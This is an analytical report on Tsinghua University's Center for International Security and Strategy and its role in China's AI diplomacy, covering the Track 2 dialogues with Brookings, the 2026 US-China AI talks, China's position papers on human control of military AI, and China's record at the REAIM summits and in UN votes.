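# Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and China's Official AI Diplomacy

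## What CISS is and in what sense it is semi-official

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) dates the center's founding to 7 November 2018 and gives one of its two objectives as offering policy suggestions for decision-making. The online directory On Think Tanks also lists the aim of helping foreigners understand China's ideas and policies. Artificial intelligence became a main subject for CISS in October 2019, when it began a series of unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

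CISS works in Track 2 diplomacy, as opposed to Track 1, which is talks between governments. Track 2 participants are scholars, former officials and retired officers who do not formally represent their governments. This means they cannot sign anything that binds a state, but they can try out proposals that a serving official would first have to clear with superiors.

Four people are prominent in CISS's work on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is the center's founding chairperson. Da Wei, a professor of international relations, is director according to CISS's published staff list, although a CISS notice from October 2026 calls Fu Ying the director. Xiao Qian is a deputy director and the vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, a separate research body. Sun Chenghao, a fellow, writes on AI in US-China relations.

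The Chinese government has set out its own position on the subjects they write about, chiefly in three documents:

- December 2021: a position paper on regulating military uses of AI, which China submitted to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons.
- October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing AI worldwide, which President Xi Jinping announced.
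- July 2024: a UN General Assembly resolution, proposed by China, on capacity-building, meaning help for developing countries to gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI.

### Four tests

A semi-official body has close ties to a government and often conveys its views, but cannot make commitments on its behalf. *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, sorts Chinese think tanks by affiliation. "Official" think tanks are units inside party or state organisations; they have the most direct effect on policy and the least freedom. "Semi-official" ones belong to public bodies such as universities, which oversee them but give them more freedom in their research. "Civil" ones do not belong to a public body and must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs.

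CISS is semi-official on that scheme, but so is every other research centre at a Chinese public university, so the label alone does little to help a reader interpret a particular essay. Four tests make it more specific: personnel (whether the people who run the centre hold or once held party or state office), commissioned work (whether government bodies order and pay for research), access to the officials who make decisions, and message (how far the centre's texts repeat the government's). The first three concern the institution itself. The message test requires a comparison subject by subject, since a centre may agree with the government on one matter and disagree on another.

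CISS has clear personnel ties to the Chinese government. Fu Ying, whose job for years was to explain official positions to foreigners, joined the foreign ministry in 1978. According to her CISS profile, *FU Ying*, she was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom before serving as vice minister from 2009 to 2013. She then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the congress's spokesperson until 2018, when she became the committee's vice-chairperson.

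Tsinghua supervises CISS through a management committee headed by Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee. The other members also hold university posts, and no ministry has a seat. The academic committee draws its members more widely and includes Yao Yunzhu of the China Association of Military Science, along with well-known professors such as Yan Xuetong and Wang Jisi. The party therefore has direct oversight of CISS, as it does in Chinese universities generally, and the foreign ministry has indirect oversight through a person who left the ministry in 2013.

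There is less evidence about commissioned work. *Support Us*, CISS's appeal to donors, says the centre operates "primarily with social donations" and invites commissioned research as another form of support, but it names neither donors nor clients. Some of the money for the centre's best-known AI project came from abroad. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024) credits two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, with funding the meetings with Brookings.

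Government commissions would not set CISS apart in any case. Fudan IIS, an institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, has had 73 government research projects since 2012, 38 of them at national level and 22 for ministries, according to its *Key Cooperative Research Institute for Policy Studies*. It also has a formal partnership with the foreign ministry for 2025 to 2027. Such work is common among Chinese university institutes, so it is weak evidence that any one of them speaks for the state.

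CISS openly describes itself on its website as a centre that "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". It tells potential donors that their money can, among other uses, help Chinese scholars to "amplify China's voice".

### Access, and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Access is harder to observe than a career or a budget. The best public evidence concerns a related body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and others. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of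 Chinese-language documents.

The association was found to be a coalition of existing institutions. It showed few signs of testing advanced models, which the American and British institutes do. Its main function was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. The Institute for AI International Governance, where Xiao Qian is vice dean, was one of the two hosts of its launch.

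Singer and colleagues count Fu Ying among the "policy entrepreneurs" whom the association elevated, alongside the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who also sits on CISS's academic committee. The association's website does not mention Fu, but they infer a close connection, partly from a newspaper article she published about the launch.

The association's official standing is just as ambiguous. Its leaders claimed government support, which the Carnegie paper finds credible, though it calls the exact relationship unclear. The paper interprets this ambiguity as deliberate, allowing well-connected experts to appear abroad on China's behalf while the government avoids choosing a single winner among its institutions. It also says that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership and advise senior party figures, and that Tsinghua is exceptionally well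 placed for this.

CISS passes the access test on this evidence, though more through individuals than as an institution. It can also bring state bodies into discussions. According to CISS, participants in a seminar on the risks of military AI at Tsinghua on 1 July 2026 included the Academy of Military Sciences, the armed forces' main research institution, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank. CISS's *Events Exchanges* records that Fu Ying led the Chinese delegation to the Arctic Circle Assembly in Iceland in October 2026. This evidence does not show what officials do with the advice they get.

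CISS therefore differs from a ministry institute such as the China Institute of International Studies, which goes back to a body that Premier Zhou Enlai set up under the foreign ministry in 1956. It is even less like a government delegation. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* identifies the state planning commission and the foreign ministry's arms control department as candidates to lead official AI talks for China, with the finance ministry as a possible co-lead, all of which can negotiate. CISS is also not independent in the way Brookings is, since a party official chairs the committee that manages it.

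### The dialogues abroad and what they produced

The talks with Brookings are the longest-running. Hass and Kahl describe regular meetings in neutral countries that continued through two American administrations and the pandemic. The two teams wanted to learn how each side decides to use AI in national security systems, and whether they could agree on limits to acceptable use. They had met nine times by February 2024, and the twelfth round took place in Munich in February 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 by June 2026.

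Each side has published project reports and three reports on terminology. The terminology work is the most concrete product. According to the entry in CISS's *Research*, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk at the Munich round, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine of them. They kept the definitions separate, so readers can see where Chinese and American usage differs.

The phrase "loss of control" shows why this is worth doing, since two governments could promise each other to prevent it and have different events in mind. In a January 2026 text, CISS explained that the Chinese literature has no settled definition of the phrase and generally treats it as the opposite of control, so that anything short of the threshold for control counts as a loss of it. On this reading, whether a system is out of control depends on where the threshold is set, and a system may be out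 of control before it has done any harm.

The 2026 report is a Chinese product. Five researchers from the CISS project team each signed an essay, on subjects from AI safety to disinformation, drawing on what they had heard in the dialogue. The report is evidence of their views after 14 rounds, but not of American agreement.

In 2024 and 2025, CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation in Geneva, held four dialogues with Europeans on the effects of AI on international security. Think tanks, technology companies and international organisations sent participants. CISS published the results in *SUMMARY AND KEY OUTCOMES* (2026).

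The session with the Carnegie Endowment on 3 April 2025 was smaller and took place online. According to CISS (2025), which co-hosted the session, the themes were competition and cooperation between the two powers, and the spread of AI in developing countries. The participants agreed that the countries should coordinate more on safety standards and share their experience of regulation. They also discussed a global mechanism to monitor misuse of AI by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, but CISS did not report agreement on one.

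Contacts with international organisations have been more occasional. Researchers from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) joined Chinese military researchers at the military AI seminar of July 2026. CISS and the International Committee of the Red Cross held a two-day symposium in Beijing in December 2025 on the responsible use of technology in humanitarian work, and CISS published a report the following May. CISS reported that a delegation from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, visited on 19 November 2026 to discuss a newer topic, the overlap between AI and biotechnology.

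### The official talks

The governments have met far less often. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, discussing the technology's risks and global governance. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The governments did not hold a second session for more than two years, though President Donald Trump and Xi left open the possibility of cooperation on AI after meeting in Busan in 2025.

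During Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, both presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that the Chinese announcement gave no details of scope, while the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of a plan to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. The session took place in September, four months after the agreement, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official description of the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

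Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, who called the session the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. So trade officials were in charge of the channel, rather than the arms control diplomats or the security scholars who had spent years on the subject.

Days later, at the Washington summit, the leaders named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence, according to the White House fact sheet quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. They also agreed to a further exchange by November and a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump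 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda in the Reuters text *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

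Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both leaders agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI and not to launch a major military operation without a human taking part. The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In the Xinhua readout republished by Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The readout does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's remark, not as an agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding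 would work. Until Beijing publishes something closer to Bessent's wording, the safer reading is that the two leaders share a general principle, which the United States has described more specifically than China has.

### Did the unofficial talks shape the official ones?

Participants in Track 2 are fairly cautious about what it achieves. In the 2026 report, Sun calls it a supplementary channel that keeps communication going and builds expert consensus that "can eventually support official talks". Xiao argues in the same volume that such exchanges reduce misunderstanding. Neither identifies a government decision that came out of a CISS meeting.

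The incident channel initially looks like a candidate. In May 2026, Xiao listed communication mechanisms for AI incidents among the narrow steps the two countries could take. On 3 September, three weeks before the summit, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposed that the relevant agencies begin with designated emergency contact points. The governments then agreed on a channel.

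But the timing proves little. Stan reports that the American side proposed an alert system at the talks before the summit. The idea was also circulating widely in China. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had recommended incident reporting and crisis communication in May, two days after Xiao. The same goes for the resumption of official talks. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, but Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called in January for the official dialogue to resume.

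Xiao's September article is evidence of some distance between the centre and the government. She wrote that Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the dialogue and had left the United States to shape much of it. As deputy director, she would have had little reason to write that if she knew the centre's proposals were already China's negotiating position. The article reads more like an attempt to push the government from outside, in public and in English. She added that experts had already discussed many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles were political, in effect conceding that Track 2 can do preparatory work but must then wait for governments to act.

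The safety association is a better-documented case of unofficial contact changing something in China. Singer and colleagues trace how Chinese scientists joined international statements and summits on AI risk, saw other countries create safety institutes, and pressed for one at home. They also suggest that the group may have influenced the thinking of China's leaders, citing a speech by Xi. This history shows that unofficial contact can have an effect in China, though it involves a wider circle than CISS and took place mostly through scientific meetings.

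There is documented overlap between what CISS authors proposed and what the governments later agreed, and some people could have carried ideas from one to the other. There is no record that anyone did, but Track 2 participants usually keep their discussions confidential, so the lack of a record does not show that they had no influence.

Critics also question Beijing's motives. The Carnegie paper argues that Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while economic growth remained its more immediate priority. On that view, dialogue can serve as a substitute for regulation at home. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported talking to China but warned after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum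 of specialists, examined the "uncertain promise" of even the official channels.

CISS's podcast episode *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) devoted a segment to the bluntest objection, that Track 2 is "merely talking", and then discussed shared terminology and what companies can contribute from experience. Xiao's written answer is that a sweeping framework between the two countries is unrealistic, and she prefers narrow subjects on which both have something to lose, such as a malfunction that one side mistakes for an attack. Talk is useful in such cases because an official who receives a warning needs to know what the other side means by the words in it, and the glossaries directly serve that need. They do not address the objection about motive, which China could answer only through its domestic policy.

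## Human control of military AI: the 2021 position paper and CISS authors

China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a CCW review conference in December 2021. Li called for international rules to prevent an arms race and said China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority, the South China Morning Post reported. The paper's requests, grouped under eight headings, apply to all countries, including China, but are not legally binding.

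| Heading | What China asks of states |
|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop and use military AI prudently. Do not seek absolute military advantage. Avoid miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance. |
| Military policies | Never use military AI to start a war, pursue hegemony or undermine another country's sovereignty. States may still develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence. |
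| Law and ethics | Make sure new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. Reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse. |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control and try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Protect AI data and restrict its military use. |
| Research and development | Exercise self-restraint. Build human-machine interaction into a weapon's whole life cycle, hold humans finally responsible and train operators. |
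| Risk management and control | Regulate by tier and category. Avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and limit proliferation. |
| Rules-making | Work multilaterally, and with companies and researchers, towards a universal international regime. |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries to govern AI. Do not draw ideological lines or overstretch national security, and remove barriers to peaceful technology. |

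China's demand that states not seek "absolute military advantage" concerns their aims. China does not ask them to give up an ordinary advantage, and under the next heading it accepts that they will go on developing advanced weapons. It also does not say how much superiority would be absolute, so a state with much better drones than its rival could claim to comply while the rival accused it of breaking the rule.

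In its 2021 position paper, China says that "relevant weapon systems" "must be under human control", but only that "efforts must be made" to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. Being able to suspend a weapon does not require a person to approve each target, so a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself could satisfy the demand if an operator can call it off. China does not say which weapon systems are relevant.

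Tiered and categorised regulation means stricter rules for some uses of AI than for others. Presumably a program that schedules truck repairs would face lighter rules than one that identifies targets. However, the paper does not list any tiers or give a criterion for sorting systems into them.

China's paper also does not propose banning any weapon, define an AI weapon or human control, or include any means of verification, such as inspections or declarations. It does not mention nuclear weapons. A paper meant to open a discussion can reasonably leave such matters to negotiators, but a government could endorse all eight headings without changing any of its weapons programmes. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, attributes the paper to Beijing's wish to appear a responsible international player. General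 principles would serve that purpose without committing China to much.

### A hard case: the 2022 working paper

China filled some of these gaps in August 2022, in a narrower document for the CCW's expert group. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

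- Lethality: it carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

China suggested a legal instrument against weapons with all five characteristics, modeled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Its use must also respect the basic rules of humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

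In a hypothetical case, an operator marks out an area ten kilometres square, sets an attack drone to look for tanks and launches it. The drone searches for up to two hours and attacks the first vehicle that matches its stored images. It has no radio link, and its software does not change in flight.

This drone is lethal, and nobody can stop it after launch. It probably counts as autonomous, although one could argue that the operator took part in the task by choosing the area and the type of target. It attacks only what it classifies as a tank, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not learn. It therefore has at most three of the five characteristics and falls outside the proposed ban.

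But the drone is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. It falls between China's two categories, and the working paper has no rule for such weapons. If the manufacturer added a radio link that let the operator abort the attack, and the drone could reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles, it would qualify as acceptable even though no person approves the strike. Enemy jamming would remove the operator's power to suspend it, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that work without a link.

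The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the US Military Academy at West Point, notes that the test is cumulative, so a weapon that lacks even one of the five characteristics can be autonomous as long as humans have "appropriate" involvement. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would cover only weapons that no army could lawfully use. China also describes its list as open, and if a weapon must meet every item, each addition would narrow the ban further.

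China favours a narrow ban because, it argues, autonomy at one stage of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. This argument has some force, since a ship's automatic missile defence, for example, has to react faster than a crew can. But it also supports careful rules for autonomous weapons outside the ban, and China would let each country decide its own measures for those.

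### What changed in later official texts

In April 2025 China sent the UN Secretary-General its broader views on military AI, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). The document kept the demands on absolute advantage and human control, and placed human control under a new heading, a "people-centered approach", alongside respect for human dignity and human rights. It also proposed testing and assessing systems by level of risk, a criterion for tiered regulation that the 2021 paper lacked. Under its proposals, countries would write their own laws to suit national conditions, and measures against risk should not hinder innovation.

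The 2025 submission omits the demand that weapons can be suspended at any time and the division of weapons into unacceptable and acceptable. China may not have abandoned either position, because the submission covers all military uses of AI, not only weapons, and a rule about stopping a weapon fits that subject less well. Still, the submission sets no minimum standard for human control.

The arms control white paper that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2025 gives "to prevent unauthorized actions" as a purpose of human control. That wording could require little more than obedience to the chain of command. In March 2026, a journalist asked a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the US military had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang's answer took a broader view of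 human control. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and letting algorithms determine life and death. That warning would also cover systems that only advise commanders. But Jiang was responding to a question about American conduct and did not say what limits China places on its own advisory systems.

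China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that China supports negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules would cover. The CCW's November 2026 review conference did not open treaty negotiations and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

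### Which ideas came first

A year before the position paper, Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, published two essays in *Noema* magazine about their first three rounds of talks. Several of the position paper's demands already appear in these essays. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, called for restraint in military AI, human oversight of weapons, and training and responsibility for the people who operate them. Fu also wrote that "the security of AI data must be guaranteed", and the position paper makes the same demand in almost the same words.

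Fu was also more open than the government about alternatives to a total ban. She wrote that a global consensus on a ban would be hard to reach and that militarisation was "all but inevitable". The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to show where a human role was needed. The government later adopted the general idea of tiers, but not the five levels.

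These ideas could reach officials. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the two think tanks invited official observers to the dialogue and sent summary reports to government departments. Xiao and colleagues add in their 2026 report that CISS does research commissioned by ministries, including the foreign ministry, though they do not name the projects. But some ideas clearly passed from officials to CISS. Fu cites a global data security initiative that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had announced in September 2020, so her point about data may have followed official policy. The order of publication makes it plausible, but does not show, that CISS helped to shape the position paper.

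### Making human control specific

In their 2024 article, Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng, a non-resident fellow at CISS, returned to grading. They suggested a framework for classifying levels of autonomy and intelligence in weapons, then using publicly available information to sort actual weapons accordingly. This goes further than the official texts. In 2022, China encouraged work on criteria for autonomy but did not propose that outsiders grade existing weapons.

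They also reported that the Chinese and American teams had agreed on 25 terms, but that disagreement over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence remained an obstacle. A system can have one without much of the other. A simple mine acts without an operator but has almost no intelligence, while a sophisticated image-recognition program may only advise its operator, so a single scale would misplace one of them.

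Open-source grading is also difficult because, as Colin Kahl of the American team explained in a Brookings collection on military AI, it is extremely hard to tell from the outside whether a drone or satellite contains AI software. An analyst can count drones in photographs but cannot see whether their software waits for a human command. The method might work for weapons that manufacturers advertise in detail, but much less well for those that governments keep secret.

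The collection *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* opens with an essay by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Governments would then decide which causes to govern first, ranking them by risk, the number of foreseeable scenarios or how soon the technology will be ready. The replies by Sun Chenghao and Xiao differ a good deal.

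Sun wrote that asserting that human control exists "is not sufficient" and that control must be demonstrable, because in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval with little real chance to intervene. Sun would require nuclear command and target identification in lethal operations to keep a human "in the loop", where the system waits for a person's decision, or "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. Sun would allow some surveillance and logistics systems to gradually run without either. Sun also proposed advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and, over time, binding arrangements.

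This is the clearest case of a CISS author going beyond the government's position. The official texts require human control but do not require states to demonstrate it. Sun's standard would also change the result for the hypothetical drone with a radio link, because an abort button would not be enough if the operator had three seconds to use it and no picture of the target.

Xiao (2025), in a reply also titled *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, stayed closer to official language. She described US-China competition as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure, and called basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". The policies she criticised were mostly American, even though the concept of a security dilemma does not assign blame: export controls, investment screening and exclusive technology alliances. She did not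 discuss how a person would control a weapon. By September 2026 she was arguing, more practically, that the two countries could build AI safety despite mutual distrust.

Sun and Xiao both use the phrase "red lines" in their replies, but they mean different things by it. Sun means military uses of AI that every major power should rule out, while Xiao means sensitive areas where the two countries cannot cooperate, marked off so that they can work together elsewhere. An agreement between two governments to "establish red lines" could therefore mean either banning certain weapons or no longer discussing them.

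### Nuclear weapons and incidents

China and the United States have agreed most clearly on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both record the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI. The first Chinese account omits this call, but the ministry's spokesperson included it a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

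In the CISS report of June 2026, Sun correctly dates this understanding to November 2024, while Qi Haotian dates it to December. Both describe it as covering control of nuclear weapons in general, but the leaders spoke only of the decision to use them. The difference matters for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems used to warn nuclear forces, direct them and order them to fire. If an AI program misreads radar data and reports an attack, its report may determine what the president decides, even though the program does not make the decision.

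Sun writes in the report that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is "unrealistic" and that the two countries should consider AI's benefits as well as its risks. Sun recommends that they break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the danger at each and agree on red lines, but does not say where the lines should fall. Kahl's contribution to the Brookings collection includes one possible red line, a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3.

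Sun would also extend the Lima principle to Britain, France and Russia, and to other strategic systems with high deterrent value. Neither step appears in the accounts of the Lima meeting. Sun leaves the choice of systems to Track 2 talks, and advises both governments to build on agreed principles first and not rush into detailed military dialogue. This advice is more cautious than Sun's reply to Sisson, which proposes notices and reports.

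Qi is an associate professor at Peking University, so the chapter is not evidence of CISS's own view. Qi argues that keeping a human finger on the button is only part of the problem, because militaries are embedding AI at many points in large systems of people and machines. Failures could start at any of them. For that reason Qi proposes a communication channel with a deliberately small task: to establish whether a dangerous anomaly "is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The two sides would exchange a short set of facts:

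- the time window and the sector affected
- how confident they are about who or what caused it
- any signs that someone faked the signal
- the steps they have taken to contain it.

They would not try to settle blame during the crisis. This is more concrete than the official calls for dialogue, and it would make the governments' loosely defined incident channel of September 2026 more specific. It would work only if each side believed the other's answers for at least a few hours.

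### Restraint for rivals?

The main criticism of China's position is that it restrains rivals while China builds up its own forces. A rule against absolute advantage restricts the leading country most, and Jiang used it against the United States in remarks in March 2026. As Qi notes, Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. China aims to have basically modernised its military by 2035.

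China replies in the 2025 white paper that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and that it develops military AI according to its defence needs and global military trends. Its 2022 working paper likewise describes a proper defence policy as defensive in nature. China can also fairly say that it never asked states to stop developing advanced weapons, so its own programme does not contradict the position paper.

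This reply is weak because it depends on intentions. Modernising to keep up with global trends and racing against a rival can involve the same purchases. Qi comes close to saying this, writing that China has repeatedly denied seeking an arms race but that in practice neither side is "willing, or likely, to appear weak" in military AI. Qi also doubts that the problem is simply a security dilemma, since both countries want to shift the balance in their own favour as well as protect themselves. If Qi is right, the trust that Xiao recommends would help less than she expects. Sun's proposals for advance notice and reporting, which the official texts do not include, would give outsiders some way to check China's assurance.

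## Where military AI rules should be made: REAIM and the United Nations

In its 2021 position paper, China asked states to work towards a universal regime for military AI but did not specify where they should negotiate it. Governments now discuss military AI at the United Nations and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. China takes part in both. It endorsed the document from the first REAIM summit and declined to endorse those from the next two, but it voted for a UN resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored.

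REAIM summits bring together governments, researchers, companies and international organisations. Each has ended with a document that is not legally binding and that governments can choose to endorse. Those that decline do not have to vote against it or explain themselves, so a refusal reveals less than a vote at the UN.

### China's record at the three summits

| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
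|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 50 to 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | Declined | Declined |

The number of countries reported for The Hague is around 60 in Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* and more than 50 in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. Lee calls the Call to Action "modest". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said a year later that the first summit had been more about creating a shared understanding.

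Nearly 100 countries took part in the Seoul summit, according to Fortune, but the hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not endorse the Blueprint. Brekelmans described the Blueprint as a move towards action. It covered the risk assessments states should make, the conditions for human control, and confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notification rules, that lower the risk of misreading a rival's actions. It also had a new clause on the need for states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

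Support fell at the summit in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed at first. RSIS counted 40 endorsements on 26 February, and the later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries, fewer than endorsed either earlier document. The 45 include three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan), as well as Ghana, Kenya and Senegal. RSIS attributes part of the decline to the summit's delay from the second half of 2025 and to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe.

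### What Beijing said and what others inferred

The Chinese foreign ministry did not explain China's refusal in 2024. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, listed five principles that the Chinese delegation had presented in Seoul: prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centered approach, agile governance and multilateralism. The delegation's head, Ma Shengkun, asked major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. Both statements appear in Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), which also gave no reason for China's decision but complained that foreign media had "hyped" it.

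In A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the ministry's arms control department presented the same five principles. The ministry's statement, translated in *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* from the newsletter Geopolitechs, called on countries to support the UN "in playing its due role" and to develop governance frameworks and standards "based on broad consensus". This is the closest Beijing came to explaining why it declined to endorse the document. About half of those present endorsed it, which is hardly a broad consensus, but the ministry did not give this as its reason.

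Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang gave a fuller explanation, which Geopolitechs summarises. Jin argued that China had doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use", that the framework could entrench Western technological dominance, and that some provisions might contain ideological bias. Jin also wrote that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it independently. Jin suggested that both China and the United States considered the text incomplete and saw little value in signing it because it was not binding.

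These are a journalist's inferences, and they are hard to reconcile. A document too vague and weak to matter would not have limited China's weapons development much. The two inferences could both be true if rivals could quote even a vague promise when criticising a weapons programme. But China endorsed the Call to Action, which was also general and non-binding, and China's own position paper is just as vague.

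### China's votes at the UN

China's UN votes help test such explanations because they show how it responds to similar ideas in a forum it says it prefers. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. These resolutions do not bind states. The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order, where all three are known.

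| Date | Subject | Result | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Passed, with 4 against and 11 abstaining | Abstained |
| December 2024 | Military AI (resolution 79/239) | 159–2–5 | Probably in favour |
| December 2025 | Military AI (resolution 80/58) | 167–5–5 | In favour |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| December 2025 | AI in NC3 (resolution 80/23) | 118–9–44 | Abstained |
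| Autumn 2026 | Autonomous weapons | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed |

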